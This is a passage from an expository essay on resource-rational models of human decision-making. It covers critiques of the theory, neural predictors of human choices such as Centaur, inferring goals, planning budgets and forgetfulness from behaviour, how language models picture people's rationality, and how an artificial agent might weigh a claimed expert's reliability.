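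Ma and Woodford, in another commentary, point out that modellers can choose from many kinds of limit. Some models penalise information, others steps of calculation, and others brain activity. Some set a fixed capacity, while others let people use more for a rising penalty. The choice affects what a model predicts when conditions change. A shopper who can't hold more than four prices in mind will compare four however high the stakes are, but one who finds each extra price more tiring will compare more when the stakes rise. A modeller who picks the limit after seeing the data can explain either result.

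Lieder and Griffiths agree that nobody yet has a principled way to choose the limits, but they argue that assuming optimality helps identify them. Poor performance could come from a bad strategy or from a mental limit, and a modeller who assumes the strategy is the best available can work out what the limit must be. A limit inferred this way can't count as evidence that the strategy is optimal.

The theory leaves modellers a lot of room because they can choose which environment to assume as well as which limits. For example, when two other critics, Davis and Marcus, listed failures of memory that limited capacity doesn't seem to explain, Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory might be optimal for the environments in which it evolved.

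Mandelbaum and three colleagues raised a harder case, in which people's judgements move in the opposite direction from what the evidence supports. In one experiment they describe, people lifted a 250-gram box alone and then together with two 30-gram boxes, and said the single box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths showed that this can happen if people estimate volume and density separately, let their expectations influence both estimates, and multiply the results. Their explanation is possible, but they proposed the expectations after the illusion was known. A stronger test would measure people's expectations first and then predict how heavy new boxes will feel.

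Lieder and Griffiths had less to say about Mandelbaum's other example. In a 1975 study, Christian believers read a fake news report that the writers of the New Testament had known Jesus was not divine. Those who accepted the report then believed more strongly in his divinity. Lieder and Griffiths cite published models in which people strengthen a belief because they distrust the source of the contrary evidence, but these readers had accepted the report.

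In a fair test, the modeller fixes the cost of thinking before predicting behaviour in new conditions. If the woman's shortcut was optimal when a right answer was worth $5, her time must be worth more than 2.1 cents per second, so she should also take the shortcut at $3. If she is careful at $3, the model has failed, unless the modeller can show independently that her time had become less valuable.

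Several of the experiments described earlier come close to this standard. Lieder and Griffiths timed one group of people on sorting steps before predicting which method another group would choose. Krueger and colleagues set the fee for each look, and in online chess the clock shows how much time a player has left. The theory could have failed these tests, but it mostly predicted the direction of people's adjustments correctly. It predicted the size of those adjustments less well, and Krueger and colleagues' participants looked at too little information and earned far less than the model. The flexibility objection therefore defeats many claims that a particular bias is optimal, but the theory can still be tested.

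Published successes may also make the theory look better than it is, because researchers may leave failed analyses unpublished. Lieder and Griffiths think this is plausible, though they say they have seen no evidence of it.

### A best strategy that may be too hard to find

Finding the best strategy can be much harder than making the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij for the point that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve are often intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer or brain could finish it. Mouselab's 24 cells, each open or closed, already allow millions of combinations. With 60 cells there would be about 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 36 years to check them all.

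Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution and learning have already done the search, or that people copy a strategy from someone else. This explains how a person could use a good strategy without working it out, but it doesn't show that the strategy is the best one. Evolution and learning are also searches, so if no feasible search can find the best strategy, they can't be relied on to find it either.

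Learning is slow even when there are only two strategies. If a right answer is worth $3 and the woman's time is worth one cent per second, the careful method earns her 10 cents more per question than the shortcut, after subtracting the value of her time. But her winnings vary so much between questions that she would need about 750 tries of each method before the average difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If a right answer is worth $20, the careful method's advantage rises to $2.65 per question, and about 50 tries of each would be enough.

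People can also get stuck with an old strategy. In another commentary on the article, Persaud and colleagues describe a child who adopts a narrow search strategy because she can't keep much in mind. Her memory improves as she grows up, but it isn't clear what would prompt her to look for a better strategy once the old one has become a habit.

This leaves the weaker factual claim that people tend to use strategies that work well on problems they have often met, especially when the alternatives are much worse. That fits the experiments in which people moved only part of the way from their old habits to the best policy. It also implies that the theory's predictions are less reliable when two strategies are about equally good, when a problem is new, or when conditions have recently changed. Predicting behaviour in those cases requires a theory of how people learn as well as a calculation of the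 best strategy.

### Shortcuts that would help even if thinking took no time

When experience is limited, ignoring information can reduce an estimate's variance by more than it increases the squared bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton use this to explain mental shortcuts, so their explanation doesn't depend on thinking taking time or effort.

For example, a baker wants to estimate her average sales on dry days and on rainy days. The true averages are 106 loaves and 100 loaves, and sales on individual days vary around them with a standard deviation of 15. The careful method is to average the two kinds of day separately. The shortcut is to ignore the weather and use one average for all days, which will be off by 3 loaves in each case even with unlimited records. If she has records of *n* days of each kind, the expected squared errors are

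$$\text{careful} = \frac{15^2}{n}, \qquad \text{shortcut} = 3^2 + \frac{15^2}{2n}$$

The table gives the square roots, which are the typical errors in loaves.

| Records of each kind of day | Separate averages | One average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

With only four records of each kind, ignoring the weather gives the better estimate, although both methods take a few seconds. With 40, she should take the weather into account.

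The careful method in this example naively treats four days of records as reliable. A baker who knew roughly how much the weather usually matters could count only a quarter of the difference she has observed. Her typical error with four records would then be 5.9 loaves, slightly better than the shortcut's 6.1. Extra information doesn't hurt someone who knows how far to trust it. But the improvement is only 0.2 of a loaf, so the shortcut could still be the better choice if this method takes even a little more effort. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same decision.

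*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tries to derive shortcuts from uncertainty about how reliable one's own evidence is. It uses active inference, a theory that describes agents as minimising a quantity called expected free energy. Each extra clue gives the agent information about the world but also commits it more firmly to a view of how reliable its own beliefs are, and the theory penalises that commitment. Bogdan proves that when the agent is uncertain enough about this reliability, it should stop after a limited number of good clues. Under a further condition, it makes the same choices as Take-the-Best.

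The proof's explanation still includes a penalty, but for commitment instead of time. Bogdan also tested the theory on language models instead of people. In 7,875 responses from seven models, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions with no firm basis for an answer, such as forecasts of one-off events, but not on matched questions with definite answers. The two weakest models showed no such drop. Testing whether the theory also explains human shortcuts would require experiments on people.

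Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Prediction if people are saving effort | Prediction if they are avoiding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | They use more information | No change |
| Lower fees for looking | They use more information | No change |
| More past examples to learn from | Little change | They use more information |
| Being told how much each clue should count | Little change | They use more information |

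People do save effort. Krueger and colleagues' participants knew the probability of every outcome but still looked at fewer payoffs when looking was more expensive. Experiments by Binz, Gershman and colleagues showed that what people know about the clues also matters.

The difference matters in practice. If the baker has only four records of each kind of day, a bonus for accuracy might persuade her to start keeping separate averages, which would make her estimates worse.

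### Learning to predict choices from data

Machine-learning models, which find patterns in data on people's choices, also challenge the theory, but their success depends heavily on the amount of data. In a 2015 competition that Ho and Griffiths describe, entrants received data on 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict how often people would choose each gamble in new pairs. Models by psychologists and economists tended to predict better than standard machine learning, and the winning model combined several known heuristics. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models predicted better than the psychological theories.

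Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) then used more than 10,000 pairs. They wrote each classic theory as a formula with a gap in it and had a neural network, a program that can learn almost any mathematical function, fill the gap. For expected utility theory, the formula makes the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of payoff *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the network learns the utility function *u*. For prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, the network also learns a function that distorts each *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Peterson and colleagues compared these versions with a network that could use the features of both gambles in any way.

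When trained on all the data, the unconstrained network predicted better than every existing theory. But a model that mixed the classic theories reached the same performance with far less data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports a similar benefit from building a psychological model's assumptions into a neural network when data are scarce.

A readable formula can also predict people's choices in these gambles well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searched for short formulas using 8,931 of the problems. The program found a version of prospect theory that predicted people's preferences with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 82.33% for the version that Peterson and colleagues' network had learned.

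These results are a weak test of resource rationality. Expected utility theory and prospect theory don't account for the time and effort that thinking takes, so a model that predicts choices better than they do might not predict better than a resource-rational model. The results do show regularities in people's choices that the classic theories miss.

Researchers have found the same in the horizon task, where people learn by trial and error. Players choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. Exploring an unfamiliar machine is more useful when more choices remain. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compares models of these choices on a scale where 0 means no better than a minimal baseline and 1 means perfect prediction. The standard cognitive model scored 0.22, and seven neural networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. Some of what the standard model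 treated as random error was therefore predictable.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended this approach to psychology experiments in general. They transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created a model called Centaur by training an existing language model, Llama, on these transcripts to predict what each participant would do next. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

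The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model assigned to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the hand-built cognitive models 0.56 and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the hand-built model in all but one experiment.

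Centaur also did well on some tasks it had not trained on. When an experiment replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the cognitive model. In a game with three slot machines instead of two, the figures were 66% and 38%, and guessing would give 33%. On logic questions from a law school admission test, Centaur reached 19% and Llama 15%. Binz and colleagues did not include a cognitive model for these questions because they saw no way to build one from the training experiments.

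The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists usually fit these models to one person at a time. For new tasks, they reused parameters from the most similar old experiment. This is a fair way to measure how well each model predicts the behaviour of new people, but the 38% may mainly show that parameters fitted to a game with two machines don't suit a game with three.

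Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a model that predicts people will repeat their last choice. Suppose one of two slot machines pays better for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A typical player changes machines only once or twice, so the model predicts her choices well. But if the model plays the game itself, it may never change machines.

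Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play the slot machines by itself, it adapted weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. In the horizon task, it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task and explored to a similar degree. These results are compatible, because a model can match people's total earnings and exploration while its choices follow a different pattern over time.

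Critics also questioned what Centaur had learned. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, gave it a false instruction to always answer J. A model that followed the instruction should have predicted people badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks tested. On two of the tasks, it did so even when it was given only the previous choices. Centaur may partly rely on habits in people's responses, such as repeating or alternating answers.

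In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this explanation on about thirty experiments, using smaller models trained in the same way. When they hid the content of the problems and the feedback but left people's choices visible, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance. So habits in the sequence of choices explain some, but not most, of these models' success.

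Other critics question what such a model can explain. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that critics noted it could recall far more digits than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. These are strong objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less to someone who only wants to forecast behaviour in situations that resemble the training experiments.

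### Familiar tasks and new ones

Oh and Gobet's results show how much that resemblance matters. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight of their models scored between 0.51 and 0.54, about the same as their reproduction of Centaur, although the models ranged in size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion adjustable numbers. On 18 new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. Only three of the 14 models they trained on human choices beat the best language model without that training. Nobody has published hand-built models for the new experiments, so the study can't show whether a theory would have done better.

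*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) compared several AI models, including Minitaur, with a reference for each task. Minitaur is a smaller version of Centaur that Binz and colleagues say generalises less well. The table shows Hou's scores converted into the typical probability that each method gave to people's actual responses.

| Task | Guessing | Minitaur | Task-specific reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 50% | 66% | 67% |
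| Judgement from several clues | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| Choice between options with several attributes | 50% | 49% | 83% |
| Card sorting with a hidden rule that changes | 25% | 26% | 43% |
| Mouselab planning game | 20% | 12% | 25% |

Hou's reference models did better than Minitaur on eight of the nine tasks that measured how well models predict human responses. Minitaur did worse than guessing in the Mouselab game, where people pay to uncover information before choosing a route. This is the kind of decision that resource-rational models describe best. But some of the reference models had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people they predicted, so the table doesn't show how well they would transfer. Namazova and colleagues also found that a task-specific model predicted card sorting better than the full-sized Centaur, which wasn't trained on that task.

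Hou also found that, in the horizon task, all eight AI models tested adjusted their behaviour less than people did when they had more choices ahead. Resource-rational models, by contrast, usually predict larger adjustments than people make.

The evidence therefore favours learned models for predicting new people on familiar tasks, but it doesn't settle which approach is better when the task changes. A fair test would fit both kinds of model to the same earlier experiments, change the stakes or the time, effort or money needed to get information, and compare their predictions without fitting either to the new data. A resource-rational model can recalculate the best strategy for the new conditions, while a learned model must already have learned the right pattern from its examples.

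Researchers can also use a learned model to improve a theory. Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They first tried a rule, suggested by another AI model, of choosing the product with more good ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this reduced the score from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

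## Can an observer tell from behaviour how carefully someone thought?

An observer can sometimes tell how carefully a person thought, but only by making assumptions about what the person wants, what they know and which methods they could have used. A man who signs an expensive phone contract may like something about it that other customers don't care about. He may wrongly believe that the alternatives cost more. Or he may have signed without comparing them. He would sign and later renew in all three cases, so those choices alone don't show which explanation is right. An adviser should leave him alone if he likes the contract, correct him if he has the prices wrong, and give him more time if he was in a hurry.

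### Why behaviour alone can't separate aims from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching for longer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a man takes $5 instead of $3, then takes $5 instead of a tenth of $80, which is $8. At least four explanations fit both choices.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
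|---|---|
| As much money as possible | He picks what looks best for his aim, but slips up when he has to do arithmetic |
| Exactly the options he took | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that happens to produce these choices |
| As little money as possible | He picks what looks worst for his aim, but slips up when he has to do arithmetic |

An observer can extend each explanation to cover whatever the man does next. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by assuming that the observer already knows the man's policy π, which is what he would do in every possible situation. The observer then has to find his aims *R* and his planner *p*, the process that turns aims into actions, biases included, such that

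$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any aims, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner could produce π whatever the aims were. As a result, whatever an assistant does, the man's behaviour fits some aims under which the assistant loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation that fits must be able to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of it. "He wants exactly what he does" consists of that description and one short instruction, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The theory that he wants as little money as possible is the sensible theory with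 two minus signs added, one on the aims and one on the planner, so it is almost as simple as the sensible one.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, but the result about reversed aims doesn't depend on it. That result is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants money or wants to get rid of it.

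People still judge each other's aims and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. One such assumption is that people generally act to get what they want. No experiment could replace this assumption, because the theory that people want the opposite and act against their own wants predicts the same behaviour in every experiment.

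Experiments can help with the rest. If the man takes the $8 once he has a calculator, arithmetic was probably the problem. This inference assumes that a calculator doesn't change what people want. Without that assumption, he might have a special taste for sums of money that he has checked on a calculator.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource-rational models can supply the missing assumptions. They think it would be extremely difficult in practice to show that human biases were optimal in some ancestral environment, and that doing so would wrongly treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This is a good objection to inferring people's limits from evolution, but a weaker one when researchers measure those limits separately, as Lieder and Griffiths did in their sorting experiment.

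### What a few choices reveal

With enough assumptions, an observer can learn something from even two choices. Suppose an observer doesn't know *c*, the value of a second of time to the woman who can use a careful method (95% accurate, 40 seconds) or a shortcut (80% accurate, 5 seconds). She should be careful only when a right answer is worth more than about 233 seconds of her time. If she takes the shortcut when a right answer is worth $2, *c* must be above $0.0086. If she is careful when it is worth $3, *c* must be below $0.0129. Her time is therefore worth between about $31 and $46 an hour.

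The accuracy of the range depends on the observer's other figures. The table shows what the same two choices would imply if one of those figures were different.

| Assumption | Value of her time, in dollars per second |
|---|---|
| The figures above are right | 0.0086 to 0.0129 |
| The careful method takes her 60 seconds | 0.0055 to 0.0082 |
| The careful method is only 90% accurate | 0.0057 to 0.0086 |
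| She takes pride in being right, so a right answer is worth twice as much to her | 0.0171 to 0.0257 |

Every row predicts the shortcut at $2 and the careful method at $3, so the observer will keep predicting her correctly as long as nothing else changes. The rows give different predictions if, for example, a new tool takes 20 seconds off the careful method. An observer who believed the method took 40 seconds would then expect her to switch to it at stakes between $0.86 and $1.29, while one who believed it took 60 seconds would expect the switch between $1.27 and $1.91. Timing her once would be an easier way to find out how long the method takes.

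Sometimes the observer sees only her answers and doesn't know which method she used. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that she was careful:

$$\frac{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{careful})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

If the two methods seemed equally likely beforehand, a right answer raises the probability that she was careful only from 50% to 54%, because the shortcut is usually right too. A wrong answer lowers it to 20%. If she used the same method for ten questions, the probability is 85% if she got them all right and 54% if she got nine right.

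### Does a fast answer mean less thought?

Response times can be much more informative than answers. If the woman had only these two methods, an answer after five seconds would show that she took the shortcut. But some people answer quickly because they already know the answer.

Whether a fast answer more likely comes from an expert or from a novice using the shortcut depends on how common experts are in the group. Suppose experts are right 95% of the time after five seconds, while half of novices use the shortcut and half use the careful method. If half the group are experts, a fast answer comes from an expert two times out of three and is right 90% of the time. If only a tenth are experts, a fast answer comes from an expert 18% of the time and is right 83% of the time.

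Slow answers are ambiguous too. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. If she expects the others to reason that way, she should pick 22, and so on down towards zero. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Johannes Buckenmaier in which players who took longer tended to choose numbers that require more of these steps. But a long pause doesn't show that the effort worked, since players in the chess games studied by Anderson and colleagues sometimes blundered after thinking for a long time.

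An observer can learn more by changing the stakes. Someone who was hurrying should slow down when a right answer becomes more valuable, while an expert who already knows the answer has no reason to. The observer needs to see many answers, because response times are noisy, even in online chess.

### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

Programs that infer people's goals have usually treated mistakes as random noise. The standard model is the economists' logit formula, which computer scientists call the Boltzmann model. In this model, small mistakes are more common than large ones, but the difficulty of finding the best action has no effect on their frequency. Someone is therefore as likely to miss an obvious $20 as $20 that takes an hour of calculation to find.

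*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models people who plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. One test uses a maze with three gems behind locked doors, in which each key opens one door and then disappears. The program infers from a player's moves which gem she wants.

1. It starts with a set of guesses about her goal, ten for each gem.
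2. For each guess, it simulates a player with that goal. It draws a random planning budget, which limits how many positions the simulated player examines, and finds a promising partial route within that budget.
3. When the real player moves, guesses that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it.
4. When a simulated player reaches the end of her partial route, or ends up somewhere she did not expect, she plans again with a new budget.
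5. The probability of each gem is the share of the total weight on guesses that name it.

This lets the program recognise a goal the player will never reach. In one case, a player used up her key on the first door to the blue gem without noticing that she would need two more keys. The program still inferred that she wanted the blue gem. In another, a player passed a key she needed and had to go back for it. The noise-based method kept favouring the yellow gem after she turned round, because it treats turning back as a likely random slip.

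The program also saves computation because it plans only as far ahead as each simulated player does. In the gem maze, it took under a second per move on average, while a noise-based method that tried to solve the maze for every gem beforehand took 154 seconds and did no better than chance.

Most of the players in these tests were simulated, but two small pilot studies involved real people. In one, eight people watched ten routes and judged which gem the player wanted. The program's judgements correlated 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a noise-based method that had seen the complete routes in advance. In the other, five people played the games themselves. Three-quarters of the way through, the program's best guess was right 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a game with five possible goals. For simulated players who planned just as the program assumed, the figures were 73%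 and 87%.

The method seems to work on real people, though five players is a very small sample. It also needs a complete list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the range of likely planning budgets in advance, so their program inferred what players wanted but did not measure how much each one planned.

### Inferring how far someone thought ahead

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use an agent's actions to estimate how much it planned. Their method works for anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. Suppose a chess program would choose move A if it stopped after 10 steps, move B after 50 and move C after 200. A player who thinks like the program and chooses B probably stopped between 50 and 200 steps. One move is weak evidence, but many moves together can narrow the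 range.

In general, the probability that a person takes action *a* in situation *s* is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{b} P(b)\; P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

where *b* is her budget, the number of steps she takes before stopping, and *R* is what she wants. The method looks for the aims and the spread of budgets that make her observed actions most probable. The calculation is cheap because a single long run of the algorithm passes through all the shorter ones on the way.

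Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes, on chess, and on a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will interpret a word. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next move or the colour the speaker meant.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Inferred budgets | Rival model |
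|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Five simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Real people | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Real people | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Real people | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | Real people | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The rival models add random noise in the mazes and the colour game. In chess, the rival model varies how much players rely on first impressions instead of searching ahead.

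The large advantage in the maze was the easiest to achieve, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumes. With real people, the improvement was tiny or absent. In the colour game, a model with no reasoning about the other person was right 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the time limit, the player's rating and the opponent's rating. Jacob and colleagues fitted each group separately, so the method did not force the budgets to rise with the time limit. That rise is therefore good evidence that the budgets measure something like effort. The link with ratings is harder to interpret, because a good move, like a fast answer, can come from knowledge or from thought. The method gives every player the same first impressions of a position, so a master who sees the right move at once will look like someone who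 searched for a long time.

### Inferring what someone has forgotten

A person can also think carefully and still choose badly because she has forgotten something. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) built a program that estimates how quickly a user forgets and adapts its help accordingly. Their simulated user looks at an object in one room, then walks down a corridor and has to choose the end that shows the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. If θ is 0.4, the memory of a single glimpse has an 8% chance of lasting five steps.

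The user knows how bad her memory is and plans around it. If she forgets nothing, she looks once and goes straight to the right end. At θ = 0.4 she stays to look several times, and at 0.7 she also goes back to check again. If she forgets everything immediately, she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed she had perfect memory would find most of this behaviour irrational.

To infer θ, the program considers eleven values from 0 to 1 and simulates many possible memories for each. After every move, it

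1. lets some of the simulated memories fade at the rate θ implies,
2. works out what a user with those memories would believe,
3. calculates how likely that user was to make the move it has just seen, and
4. gives more weight to the values of θ that made the move likely.

Different values can produce the same behaviour for a while. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the program's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling. On average, the program's error fell by 90% within 45 moves.

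Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen, or tell her where to go. It was penalised slightly for a reminder and more for telling her where to go. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and often reminded moderately forgetful ones, usually just before they had to choose. It told the most forgetful users where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it.

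Every user in these experiments was simulated. The program also had a correct model of the maze and of the way memories faded, so it had only one number to estimate. A real person who goes back to look again may be forgetful, or may remember well and want to be certain. The experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show how well it works when a user's memory fails in some other way.

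### How language models picture people

A general-purpose AI system doesn't usually contain an explicit model of human limits, only the assumptions about people it picked up in training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions by asking language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

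They also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Their rankings correlated 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated 0.97 with people's. So language models and people both seem to treat choices as signs of taste. If the chooser was in a hurry, both will tend to overestimate how much she likes what she took. Because people make the same mistake, they may not notice when an AI system makes it.

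Alekseenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in the guessing game. Five models from 2024 adjusted their guesses to how their opponents were described, but all except a small Llama model chose lower numbers than people do. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) puts the models' guesses at around 18 and people's at around 37. With a multiplier of two-thirds, 18 is the right guess if the others average 27, but if they average 37, the target is about 25. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". People also seem to expect language models to reason further than other people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose lower numbers against language models than against each other.

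A low guess doesn't prove that a model predicted skilled play from its opponents, since it may just be reproducing the textbook answer of zero. Teo's experiments give some support to this reading. In a game where players repeatedly choose how much to put into a shared pot, people's contributions decline over ten rounds as they see what others do, but those of small open models stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and don't revise it during play. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

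Whether language models are more rational than people can also depend on the setting. In one forecasting task in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models took the place of human participants and decided how strongly to react to the latest change in demand. The best reaction was 0 in a stable market, where people averaged 0.59, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where people averaged 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both markets, so they were closer to the best reaction in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one.

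Results from 2026 mostly concern language models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. But Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, and found that context affected all of them. On average, a model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive version of a product when the context suggested pleasure rather than practical need.

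People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because people who see a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of language model and context showed both changes. A language model that judged people's reactions by its own could therefore correctly predict that a shopper will treat herself but misjudge how she would respond to a higher price.

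Training on human behaviour can change a model's initial assumptions about people, as it did for Centaur. This makes Centaur better at predicting people's choices, but its predictions alone don't show whether someone made a seemingly bad choice because she was hurrying or because she wanted something unusual.

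## How far should an artificial agent trust a claim of expert knowledge?

An artificial agent should trust an answer only as far as the answer is likely to be right, and that depends on more than whether the person is really an expert. Suppose a software agent that arranges repairs for a homeowner sends a photograph of a cracked wall to a woman who says she is a structural surveyor, and asks whether the wall is dangerous. She may know little about walls, or she may know the answer but lie because she hopes to sell the repair. She may also be competent and honest but have only glanced at the photograph between jobs.

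The agent needs different evidence to judge a claimed expert's competence, honesty and care. If she is assessing a wall, for example, a certificate is evidence that she knows about walls, but it doesn't show how long she looked at this one.

### From three doubts to one probability

The agent needs to estimate her reliability, which is the probability that her answer is right on this question. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she is a real expert, and that otherwise she guesses and is right half the time. As in the earlier examples, an expert is right 95% of the time with the careful method and 80% of the time with the shortcut. Her reliability is

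$$r = e\,a + (1-e)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *e* is the probability that she is an expert and *a* is an expert's accuracy with the method she used. If she took care, *r* is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If she took the shortcut, it is 0.71. When "dangerous" and "safe" seemed equally likely beforehand, these are also the probabilities the agent should give to her answer.

If the agent already had an opinion, it should multiply its prior odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). Suppose records of similar houses make it 80% sure that the wall is safe, and she says it is dangerous. The probability of danger rises from 20% to 52% if she took care, but only to 38% if she took the shortcut, so the agent's best guess is that the wall is dangerous in the first case and safe in the second.

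Now suppose she might also lie, meaning that she says the opposite of what she believes. If she is honest with probability *h*, her reliability becomes *hr* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

| What the agent knows about her | If she took care | If she took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly an expert, certainly honest | 95% | 80% |
| 70% likely to be an expert, certainly honest | 81.5% | 71% |
| 70% likely to be an expert, 90% likely to be honest | 75.2% | 66.8% |
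| Certainly guessing | 50% | 50% |

Competence makes the biggest difference in this example. But once the agent has confirmed that she is an honest surveyor, it only has to doubt whether she took care, which changes her reliability by 15 percentage points. Lying does the most damage when the liar is competent, because an incompetent liar who reverses her guesses is still right half the time.

### What makes an expert careful

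A person who can answer a question may not think it through. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a puzzle studied by the psychologist Shane Frederick. People have to work out the price of a ball, given that buying it with a bat comes to $1.10 and that the bat is a dollar dearer. The first figure to come to mind is 10 cents, but the ball really costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got this wrong, although they could do the arithmetic.

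A resource-rational model predicts how careful an expert will be from her own stakes and the value of her time. The homeowner might lose $40,000 if the wall collapses, but that loss affects the surveyor's effort only if it matters to her. Suppose her time is worth $180 an hour, or 5 cents a second. As calculated earlier, the careful method is worth using only if being right is worth more to her than about 233 seconds of her time, or about $11.67.

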